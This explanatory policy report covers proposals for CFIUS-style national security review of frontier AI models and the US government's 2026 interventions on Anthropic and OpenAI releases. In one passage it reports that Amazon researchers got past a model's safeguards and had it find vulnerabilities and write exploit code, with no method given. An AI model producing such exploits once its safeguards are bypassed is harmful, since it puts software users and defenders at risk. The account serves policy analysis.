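# Proposals for CFIUS-style national security review of frontier AI releases and partnerships

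## What is CFIUS, and what would it mean to review AI the same way?

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and some smaller investments and land deals, for national security risks. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it, and the other eight voting members include the heads of Defense, State, Commerce and Justice. CFIUS can clear a deal, clear it with conditions, or send it to the President, who can block it or force the buyer to sell what it has already bought.

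President Gerald Ford set up CFIUS in 1975, and Congress has since widened its reach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), Congress wrote the review process into law in 1988, when Japanese firms were buying American defense suppliers. It established the committee itself in law in 2007, after a firm from the United Arab Emirates proposed to buy commercial operations at six US ports. In 2018, Congress extended the review to minority stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

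Some senators and think tanks now want a similar procedure for advanced AI. Their proposals differ in scope, but together they would cover the release of new AI models, deals that supply foreign customers with computing power, and partnerships between AI developers and other companies or governments. How much of the CFIUS process could apply to AI depends on how the committee reviews an ordinary takeover.

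### One deal, from filing to decision

In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel for $14.1 billion plus $800 million of debt, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Timeline of Nippon Steel Acquiring U.S. Steel*.

Companies in that position can file either a short form called a declaration or a longer one called a notice. A declaration has no fee, and the committee must respond within 30 days. It can clear the deal, request a notice, tell the companies that it cannot reach a conclusion based on the declaration, or open a review on its own initiative. CFIUS's *Filing Guidance* leaves the choice of form to the companies, noting only that a declaration may be efficient for deals that are less likely to raise security concerns. Most filing is voluntary, but the law requires it for some deals that involve critical technologies or a foreign government's money.

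Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel filed a joint notice in March 2024, according to Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*. CFIUS handles notices on a fixed schedule, published on its website. Treasury staff first check that the filing is complete, and a 45-day review begins the next business day. During the review, the companies have three business days to answer each follow-up question. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, has 30 days to analyze the threat.

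If the review leaves a risk unresolved, the committee opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. It normally also investigates deals that a foreign government controls or that would give a foreigner control of critical infrastructure. In "extraordinary circumstances" the Treasury can extend the investigation once, by 15 days. When the investigation ends, the committee either closes the case or refers it to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision.

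Those stages add up to 120 days, but the steel case took about nine months just to reach the President. Companies can ask to withdraw a notice and file it again, which starts a new clock. CFIUS wrote in its 2025 annual report that companies often do this to gain time to consider the committee's terms. The deadlines therefore limit the government less than they seem to, because a company that fears a refusal has good reason to ask for more time.

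On December 23, 2024, CFIUS referred the decision to President Biden because its members had been "unable to reach a consensus", according to U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel Statement on CFIUS Referring Decision on Pending Transaction* (2024). Biden prohibited the purchase on January 3, 2025, eleven days into the 15 he had to decide. President Trump later reopened the review and reversed the order, and the deal went through with a national security agreement that gives the US government some rights in U.S. Steel.

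### What a President must find

The power to block comes from section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lawyers also cite as the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4565* (2018). A President may use it only after making two findings:

1. There is credible evidence that leads the President to believe that a foreign person, by acquiring an interest in a US business or its assets, "might take action that threatens to impair the national security".
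2. Other laws do not, in the President's judgment, give adequate and appropriate authority to deal with the danger. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a broad emergency statute, does not count as one of these other laws.

The first finding sets a low bar because "might" is enough. Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Blocking the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel* (2025) reported that Biden's order used the same language about Nippon Steel, a company from a close ally. The second finding makes section 721 a backstop for cases that other laws, such as export controls and procurement rules, do not cover.

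Presidents have nonetheless made the two findings only eleven times. The Congressional Research Service lists the cases:

| Year | US business | Buyer | Sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | MAMCO | CATIC | Aerospace |
| 2012 | Four wind farms | Ralls | Renewable energy |
| 2016 | Aixtron | Grand Chip | Semiconductors |
| 2017 | Lattice | Canyon Bridge | Semiconductors |
| 2018 | Qualcomm | Broadcom | Semiconductors |
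| 2020 | StayNTouch | Shiji | Software |
| 2020 | Musical.ly | ByteDance | Digital platform (order not enforced) |
| 2024 | Real estate | MineOne | Cryptocurrency mining |
| 2025 | U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel | Steel (order not enforced) |
| 2025 | Jupiter Systems | Suirui | Audiovisual equipment |
| 2026 | EMCORE | HieFo | Semiconductors |

Nine of the eleven buyers had Chinese owners or backers. The other two were Nippon Steel and Broadcom, which was then based in Singapore. Four of the targets made semiconductors or the equipment for them, so the committee has long experience with computing hardware. No President has yet used the power against the buyer of an AI developer.

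### Conditions, and the protection that clearance brings

Blocks are rare partly because the committee usually finds terms it can accept. It cleared 95 percent of the notices filed from 2022 to 2024 and sent 0.3 percent to the President. It attached conditions when clearing 13 percent of all these notices.

CFIUS bases its negotiations with companies on a three-part risk analysis, described in *Managing National Security Risk in an Open Economy* (Wakely and Indorf, 2018). The threat is the buyer's ability or intent to do harm. The vulnerability depends on what the American business makes, whom it supplies, and how its failure or misuse would weaken national security. The consequence is what would follow if that buyer acquired that business. If the committee sees a risk, a lead agency picked by the Treasury for the case negotiates a mitigation agreement with the companies. They can accept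 its terms, propose others, withdraw and refile while they decide, or drop the deal. The committee can also impose conditions outright.

Before accepting conditions, the committee must by statute conclude that they resolve its concerns, taking into account whether they are likely to work and whether an agency can verify compliance. Agreements from 2025 barred companies from sharing certain intellectual property and required them to keep facilities and equipment in the United States, separate computer networks, and appoint a government-approved security officer or director. Agencies then monitor the companies, sometimes for years.

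In return the companies get finality, which lawyers call a safe harbor. Under the regulation in FindLaw's *Finality of actions under section 721* (2025), the government loses its power over a deal once the committee tells the parties in writing that it has concluded all action, or once the President announces that he will not intervene. The committee can reopen a cleared deal only if a party gave it false or misleading information or omitted something material, or if a party seriously breaches a mitigation agreement and no other remedy is adequate. A refusal is not final in the same way, as the steel case showed.

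Companies that skip the filing get no safe harbor, and no time limit protects them. HieFo, a Delaware company controlled by a Chinese citizen, bought EMCORE's chip business on April 30, 2024 without telling the committee. HieFo filed only after CFIUS found the deal through its own monitoring, according to ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS Strikes Again*. On January 2, 2026, twenty months after the sale, Trump gave the company 180 days to sell everything, according to the White House's *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*. He also required HieFo to certify that it had destroyed or handed over all the intellectual property that came with the business, including copies.

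### What there is to review in AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its abilities come from its weights, a large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model.

Developers release models in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers owned by the developer or a cloud company, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, turn customers away, or switch the model off. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. People can then run the model on their own machines and retrain it, for example to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

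The proposals would review model releases, foreign compute deals and lab partnerships. Model releases are the newest and most contested of the three. A foreign compute deal is a sale, lease or construction project that gives a customer abroad large amounts of AI computing power, such as a data center full of American chips. A lab partnership is an investment, license or joint project that ties an AI developer to another company or to a government.

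CFIUS offers the people who draft such proposals five features to copy:

- A joint committee. Defense, Commerce and the other departments each see part of the problem, and they have to reach one decision or tell the President that they cannot.
- A filing, in which the company describes what it plans to do and vouches for the facts. For a model this might include test results, security arrangements and a list of intended customers.
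- A deadline for each stage.
- Negotiated conditions. A developer might agree to offer hosted access only, or to let a small group of users in first.
- A power to block, which the President holds and seldom uses. Without it, companies would have much less reason to negotiate.

A proposal could also borrow CFIUS's safe harbor, but that is harder to apply to AI because a developer can retrain a model the week after clearance.

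### The missing buyer

A proposal cannot simply borrow the committee's jurisdiction. CFIUS reviews "covered transactions", which the U.S. Code defines as those in which a foreign person takes over a US business, buys or leases sensitive land, invests in a critical-technology company, or gains new rights in a business where that person already has a stake. The definition also covers arrangements designed to get around these categories.

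When an American company trains a model with American money and releases it, there is no foreign investment for CFIUS to review. If the company publishes the weights, people in Beijing or Moscow can download them the same day, but they gain no control over the company. The part of the law that covers smaller investments doesn't reach the release either. One of its triggers is an investor's access to nonpublic technical information, and an open-weight release makes the information public.

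The President's first finding raises the same difficulty because it also requires a foreign person who would acquire an interest in a business or its assets. The statute allows the President to give the committee "such other assignments" as he chooses, so he could ask its members to study AI models. On its face, though, that clause would not confer the power to block, because Congress tied that power to covered transactions.

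Lab partnerships fit the existing law better. If a foreign fund buys a stake in an American developer and gets a board seat, CFIUS may already be able to review the deal. But in most compute deals, an American company sells or leases abroad, and nobody buys a stake in the company.

The lack of a buyer also complicates the risk analysis. CFIUS starts with a named acquirer, and intelligence agencies can investigate its owners, record and government ties. A model release may have millions of users, most of them unknown on the day of the decision. Reviewers would have to assess what the worst of those users could do with the model, which depends more on its capabilities than on anyone's intentions. They could still set conditions on who can use the model if access is hosted, but not if its weights are open.

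### Review, testing and licensing

Reviewing a model is different from testing it, though people easily confuse the two because capabilities matter so much. A test measures, for example, whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this testing. To decide whether a release should go ahead, someone still has to weigh the test result against the benefits of the release, the available safeguards and what rival countries already have. CFIUS keeps analysis separate from decisions. The Director of National Intelligence supplies the threat analysis but has no vote and, by law, no policy role on the committee.

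An activity that needs a license is forbidden until the government permits it, and the applicant has to show that it meets the standard. Sending controlled technology abroad or giving it to a foreign person, for example, requires an export license. Under CFIUS review, by contrast, a deal is lawful unless the government acts against it, and the President has to make findings before he can stop it. A law that required every developer of a frontier model to file and then wait for clearance would be a licensing law for most purposes, even if a committee ran it.

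For open-weight releases, filing would have to be mandatory and the review would have to happen before publication. CFIUS can keep most filing voluntary because it can review a deal after it closes and make the owner sell the assets and destroy its copies, as it did with HieFo. Published weights, however, have no single owner whom a President could order to do this.

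## Who has proposed a CFIUS-style review of AI, and what would it do?

US senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) made the earliest of these proposals in April 2024. The comparison with CFIUS has since appeared in otherwise dissimilar publications, including a brief by a campaign group that fears human extinction and an article republished by a think tank allied with President Trump. The proposals differ on what should trigger a review and what the reviewers could do. When the senators' proposal became a bill, it no longer included the committee.

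### The Senate framework of April 2024

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King sent a short framework to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and asked the public for comments. Romney hoped it would be "a starting point for discussion", according to the Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The framework was meant only to stop foreign adversaries, terrorists and less sophisticated criminals from using advanced AI to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks, and didn't address other AI risks.

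AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). Under the framework, a model would need oversight only if its developer used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it and it was either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. A small model built only for bioengineering would therefore be exempt, whatever its capabilities, because its training would fall below the threshold. The senators took the threshold from Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, and wanted it reevaluated regularly. Reed's office described the covered models as "still yet to be developed".

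The duties would begin well before release:

- Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report big purchases and check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
- Developers would notify the overseer before they started training a frontier model. They would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft and leaks.
- Before release, developers would submit the model for evaluation and obtain a license. The evaluation could consider only the safeguards against the four risks.

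The license would come in tiers. The developer of a low-risk model could get permission to publish it openly, while a riskier model might be licensed only for vetted customers or limited public use. Like the mitigation agreements in CFIUS cases, these tiers would give the overseer options between approval and refusal. They also fit the difference between open weights and hosted access, since releasing weights openly can't be undone and the overseer would allow it only for models it had judged low-risk.

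The framework is quite different from CFIUS in other respects. It is a licensing scheme, so a developer would need permission first. The text also sets no deadline for a decision, so a slow overseer could hold back a model indefinitely without refusing it.

The senators did not settle who the overseer should be. They listed four candidates, with a line or two in favor of each:

- A new interagency body that "could be modeled on" CFIUS. It would draw on specialists from different fields and keep the main departments in contact.
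- The Commerce Department, which could use its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security.
- The Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories, knows high-performance computing and has long handled classified information.
- A new agency, on the ground that the risks of frontier models do not fit neatly into any existing agency's job.

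### The bill that dropped the committee

A bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, followed in December 2024. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary and with a budget of $50 million (AGORA, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, 2024).

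The bill gives no reason for choosing Commerce. Convenience may explain it, because Commerce already housed the AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, which could give developers technical help under the bill. The office would have to coordinate with eight agencies, including the Energy Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the National Security Agency (NSA), and each would lend it at least one employee for at least a year. Treasury, State and Justice, which all sit on CFIUS, were not on the list, though the President could add agencies. The Under Secretary would make the decisions, and none of the eight agencies would have a vote.

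Although the committee had gone, the procedure was closer to CFIUS than the framework's had been. A release would go through these steps:

1. The developer tests its model with an evaluation that the office has designed. The evaluation measures whether the model adds to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risk, compared with what a person could do without such a model.
2. The developer sends the office a written notice with the results.
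3. The office may open a review. If it does, it must finish within 90 days of accepting the notice, which is as long as CFIUS's review and investigation stages together.
4. If the Under Secretary finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks, he or she may prohibit deployment. The developer must hear of this within five days of the end of the review, with an explanation.
5. The developer can ask for another review, which the office must also complete within 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

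Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and other violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

As in a CFIUS case, the developer could go ahead if the office opened no review. The bill did not require a developer to wait for the result of a review, although the Secretary could set timelines by regulation. This might be tolerable for hosted access, because the developer could switch the model off after a late refusal, but it would be a serious problem for open weights. Unless regulations prevented it, a developer could publish the weights the same day it filed its notice.

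The bill also came close to giving developers a safe harbor, perhaps by accident. The Under Secretary could prohibit a model only within five days of finishing a review, and could start a first review only after receiving a notice. Once a model passed, it seems the office could not act against it unless the developer filed again. CFIUS can reopen a case when a company has lied to it, but the bill had no matching exception.

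"Deploy" meant giving anyone outside the developer access to the model, including a single partner company under a private arrangement. The developer's own use of the model would not count, however powerful the model was.

The bill was introduced on December 19, two weeks before that Congress ended, and lapsed (AGORA lists it as defunct). Lawmakers have not revived the committee proposal since. The three main frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026 would each create a regulator inside the Commerce Department instead, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

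### A footnote and a headline

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, calls for an independent agency in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* and mentions a committee only as a fallback. The agency would have a bipartisan panel of commissioners, like the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would license training runs above 10^25 operations, data centers and cloud providers above a certain computing capacity, and applications built on licensed models. It would ban some capabilities, including the ability to improve other AI systems, and a board within the agency could order a dangerous model shut down.

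In a footnote, ControlAI says Congress might give these powers to another body, such as the Commerce Department or "a CFIUS-like coordinating body", but it does not endorse the idea. A committee would be a poor fit for the plan. The plan's training threshold is a tenth of the senators', and every developer who wanted to build an application on a licensed model would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. Automatic approval for applications that closely resembled existing ones would reduce the workload. Even so, a joint decision by several departments makes more sense for a few important cases a year than for a stream of routine ones.

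The CFIUS comparison is much more prominent in The Wall Street Journal's *To Regulate AI, Follow the Cfius Model*, which the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, republished. The article opens with competition with China and praises Trump for removing "red tape that was strangling the industry". It warns that advanced models are already carrying out cyberattacks and might next help people develop biological, chemical and explosive weapons, and that Chinese engineers are trying to steal what American companies have built.

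These are reasons to want some kind of security review, but they do not favor a committee over a single agency. The remedy for theft is better security at the companies rather than a review, because a thief can take a model before anyone has filed for its release. Both Senate texts would have required that security separately.

The article suggests that CFIUS appeals to people who dislike regulation because its job is national security and most companies that file get their clearance. Others on the right are unpersuaded. In 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering an interagency review of models before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, objected that this would effectively require the government's approval and called the plan "arguably more intrusive" than earlier policy. The administration then issued Executive Order 14409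 and in August finalized a voluntary testing framework, which it had still not published when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

### Joint rules instead of joint decisions

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence, national security and health agencies jointly write a scale of hazard levels for AI models. They would also set the safeguards that a developer must have in place at each level.

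The idea comes from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Both systems set stricter requirements at higher levels. The AI scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. Neither Senate text included loss of control. The agencies would check the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

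Federal examiners would then apply the scale from inside the companies, as examiners already do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to facilities and models and would look at safeguards during development. Separately, the proposal would require contractors supplying AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to disclose known risks and have their models independently tested before deployment. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil liability.

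The proposal does not mention CFIUS, and it divides the work in almost the opposite way. CFIUS agencies meet over each deal without a fixed scale, whereas here the agencies would meet to write the scale and leave individual models to the examiners. This would save senior officials a great deal of time and catch problems that a release review would come too late to address, such as a dangerous model that a company uses only in-house. But the proposal gives nobody explicit power to stop a release, and it does not specify what happens if an examiner and a company disagree about a model's level.

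### How the proposals compare

The table sets the two Senate texts beside ControlAI's plan and the hazard-level proposal. "None" means that the text contains no such provision.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Remedy | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate framework, April 2024 | Notice before training and license before release, above 10^26 operations | One of four candidates, including a CFIUS-style body | None | Refuse a license or limit who gets the model | None |
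| Senate bill, December 2024 | Notice before deployment, above 10^26 operations | Under Secretary of Commerce | 90 days | Prohibit deployment | Second review, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce |
| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 operations, large computing facilities, applications | Independent commission; a CFIUS-like body as an alternative | None | Refuse a license or order a shutdown | None |
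| Hazard-level framework, November 2026 | Development of the most advanced models | Agencies set the levels; examiners check the safeguards | Six months to publish the scale | Required safeguards; liability for some defense contractors | None |

Each proposal leaves out something important from CFIUS. The 2024 framework includes a committee, a filing and graded conditions, but sets no deadline for the review. The bill set a deadline but had no committee and no negotiated conditions. The Under Secretary could only prohibit a model or allow it, so a developer who wanted a middle course would have to change the model or its safeguards and ask for a second review. ControlAI would supervise its licensees "before, during, and after development", so they would not get the finality that CFIUS offers. The hazard-level framework has neither a filing for each release nor a final decision.

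No proposal in the table gives the final decision to the President. In CFIUS, the President can decide when the agencies cannot agree, and a company knows that only an elected official can block its deal. The senators' CFIUS-style body would need another way to break a tie, but the framework does not provide one.

The proposals also concentrate on models. Neither Senate text would have reviewed individual compute deals. The bill would have required sellers of advanced chips and cloud services to collect each foreign customer's name, location and ownership and to report any customer that might threaten national security, but the sellers would not have needed clearance for the sale. ControlAI would license operators of large data centers rather than review particular deals. The bill would have applied to lab partnerships in which a developer gives its partner access to a covered model, but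 not to those that involve only money or joint research.

### The case for a committee

The senators' main argument for a CFIUS-style body was that the relevant experts work in different departments. Disease outbreak experts work at Health and Human Services, nuclear weapons specialists at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration, and computer intrusion specialists at the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Reviewing a single frontier model may require all of them.

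This is a good reason to bring the experts together but a weaker one for creating a committee, because under all four of their options the senators wanted the overseer to borrow specialists from other agencies, and the later bill showed how a single office could do so.

A committee gives each member department a vote. A biologist on loan to the Commerce Department can warn that a model would help someone make a pathogen, but the Under Secretary can overrule her. If her own department had a seat on the committee, it could refuse to agree. That protection matters most when the lead agency has other interests, and Commerce promotes American industry as well as regulating some of it. But a committee can also deadlock, as happened in the U.S. Steel case.

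The second argument is that reviewers may need classified information. Someone judging whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is accurate may need to know things that the government keeps secret. Intelligence agencies may also know which foreign groups are trying to steal a model, or what they have done with earlier ones. A civilian testing body has other information, especially from the companies themselves. Under *After Mythos*, a plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would collect threat intelligence and work with CAISI, which is better placed to gather reports from industry and outside evaluators. IAPS is arguing for sharing information, which agencies can do without making decisions together.

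ControlAI advises against putting its proposed regulator in the Defense Department or the intelligence community, because legal rules about US persons would make it hard for the regulator to work with American AI companies. A committee with a civilian chair could avoid this problem. Intelligence officials could supply an assessment, as they do for CFIUS, while another department dealt with the developer. A civilian regulator could work the same way if enough of its staff had security clearances and the intelligence agencies were willing to share information. Agencies may share more readily with a committee, since they would have a say in its decisions.

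A third argument is that a committee can tailor its decision to each case. The senators did not make this argument directly, but their tiers depend on it. Two models might score the same on a test of hacking ability and still deserve different treatment, because one developer plans hosted access with close monitoring and the other plans to publish the weights. Reviewers who can set conditions could let the first developer go ahead and ask the second to start with vetted customers.

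Without such options, the government may swing between doing nothing and shutting models down. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalled that two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of the US government. CFIUS, by contrast, resolves most of its difficult cases by imposing conditions and seldom needs to block a deal.

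Flexibility makes planning harder for developers, who cannot tell in advance what a committee will want. It also leaves more room for lobbying and political favors, since nobody can easily show that a tailored decision was wrong. A published hazard scale would be easier to plan around, but whoever wrote it would have to foresee the dangers that matter. The 2024 bill contained a partial solution that a committee could adopt. Whenever the office reviewed a model, it would have had to assess the developer's test results against standard rubrics. It would also have had to submit those rubrics to Congress, which could then have compared the office's decisions with them.

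## How did US agencies review model releases in 2026?

Congress has passed none of these proposals, but in June 2026 the Trump administration began to influence who could use the newest frontier models. It ordered Anthropic to restrict two models the company had already released and asked OpenAI to hold back one that was about to come out. No standing committee made these decisions, but several agencies took part, so the two cases are the closest the United States has come to testing interagency review.

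### From Mythos to an executive order

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The company gave access only to about 50 organizations, which searched their own code for flaws under a program called Project Glasswing. By early June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organizations. Anthropic therefore chose trusted users for a risky model before any federal policy called for this.

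In May the White House was planning its own review. Rasser recalled that Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process. That would have meant licensing, since nobody may sell a new drug until the agency approves it.

The draft order that leaked that month was much milder. It would have let developers choose to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Technology executives were due to attend the signing, but Trump called it off. The order he signed on June 2 cut the period to 30 days.

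### What the order set up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers model releases. In it, Trump gave the agencies 60 days to produce a classified test of cyber capability and a voluntary framework for developers.

The Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security led the design, with Defense acting through the NSA and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the Commerce Department, acting through NIST. The order lists the Treasury first but does not make it the chair. The list does not include State or Justice, which sit on CFIUS.

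A developer that takes part would go through these steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The Director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others in the Defense Department.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Officials must protect the company's secrets and intellectual property.
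3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, mainly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model more widely when it wishes.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so a company that uses the whole period and then gives its partners a few weeks with the model would wait well over a month before general release.

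The order includes the early stages of a CFIUS review but not the final ones. Officials get information and time to study it, but they don't have to make a finding and have no power to impose conditions or grant clearance. The test also considers only cyber capability, so the ability to help someone build a biological weapon would not bring a model under the order.

Under a disclaimer in Trump's order, nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing new AI models. The disclaimer does not ban such requirements, and another clause of the order preserves whatever powers officials have under other laws.

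The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary review system could miss risks if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short. Within two weeks, the administration had shown that it did not intend to rely on voluntary participation alone.

### The June shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Anthropic offered both through hosted access, so it kept the weights.

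Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic worked with US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers to look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Rasser. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique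 was narrow and produced nothing dangerous.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export license before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. US export rules can also apply to foreigners inside the United States, so the requirement covered foreign residents, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

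The company responded by shutting both models down for everyone, including Americans, although the order was about foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. HieFo, by comparison, got 180 days to sell the chip business it had bought without telling CFIUS. A security flaw in a model may call for faster action, but a deadline of even a few days might have let Anthropic keep serving customers whose nationality it could check.

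Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he had given no specific details. Both can be true, since he could name a type of risk without giving evidence for it. Officials may also have been worried about some of Mythos's users. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), they had told Anthropic that these users, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, were too close to China.

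The Commerce Department had often used private letters of this kind to tell chip companies that they needed a license to supply particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreigner in the world. Lawyers also questioned whether export controls apply to hosted models at all.

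Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the danger justified the response. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, blocking Fable 5 did little to limit what attackers could do. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government published no assessment to compare with the company's. In late July, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

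### How the two models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined one of the first meetings at the Commerce Department. The two models then returned separately.

Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 first. On June 26, he dropped the license requirement for organizations on a list attached to his letter, and for the foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Everyone else still needed a license, and Lutnick could change the list "at any time". He did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, although it had the stronger safeguards. This may be because Mythos 5 was going to known organizations, while Fable 5 was open to anyone.

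On June 30, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available again on July 1, so accounts give the length of the shutdown as either 18 or 19 days. Mythos 5 remained restricted to selected organizations even though the law no longer required a license. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to bring back the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

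To get this result, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests and blocks them. The company said the classifier stopped Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but would also block harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extremely strong. CAISI is part of the department that had imposed the controls, so its view of the old safeguards raises the question of whether Lutnick had consulted its testers before he acted.

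Anthropic also agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity and work with officials on procedures for future releases, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. It went further in public, offering early access to its most advanced models, as well as staff and computing power to help government testers.

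This looks much like a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but Anthropic got no safe harbor. Lutnick reserved the right to require a license again if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed, whereas CFIUS cannot reopen a cleared deal just because circumstances have changed.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been briefing officials about its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when the National Cyber Director's office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the release. Both are White House offices that advise the President and do not regulate companies. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

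OpenAI agreed, and on June 26, the day Mythos 5 began to return, it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Reports and the company differ on how much control the government had over this group. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) described case-by-case approval under unpublished criteria. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Under the June 2 order, the two sides are supposed to choose partners together, which could mean that the government approves the partners or only that OpenAI tells it who they are.

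OpenAI did not place GPT-5.6 in its most dangerous class. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI still saw reasons for caution, since such tests can't cover every way of using a model. It accepted the limited preview as a short-term step but said limited previews should not become the normal way to release models, because they keep the best tools from ordinary users and people who defend computer systems.

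CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told the news site Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. That night OpenAI announced that the model would be available to everyone on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

| Model | What the government did | Who had access in the meantime | How it ended |
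|---|---|---|---|
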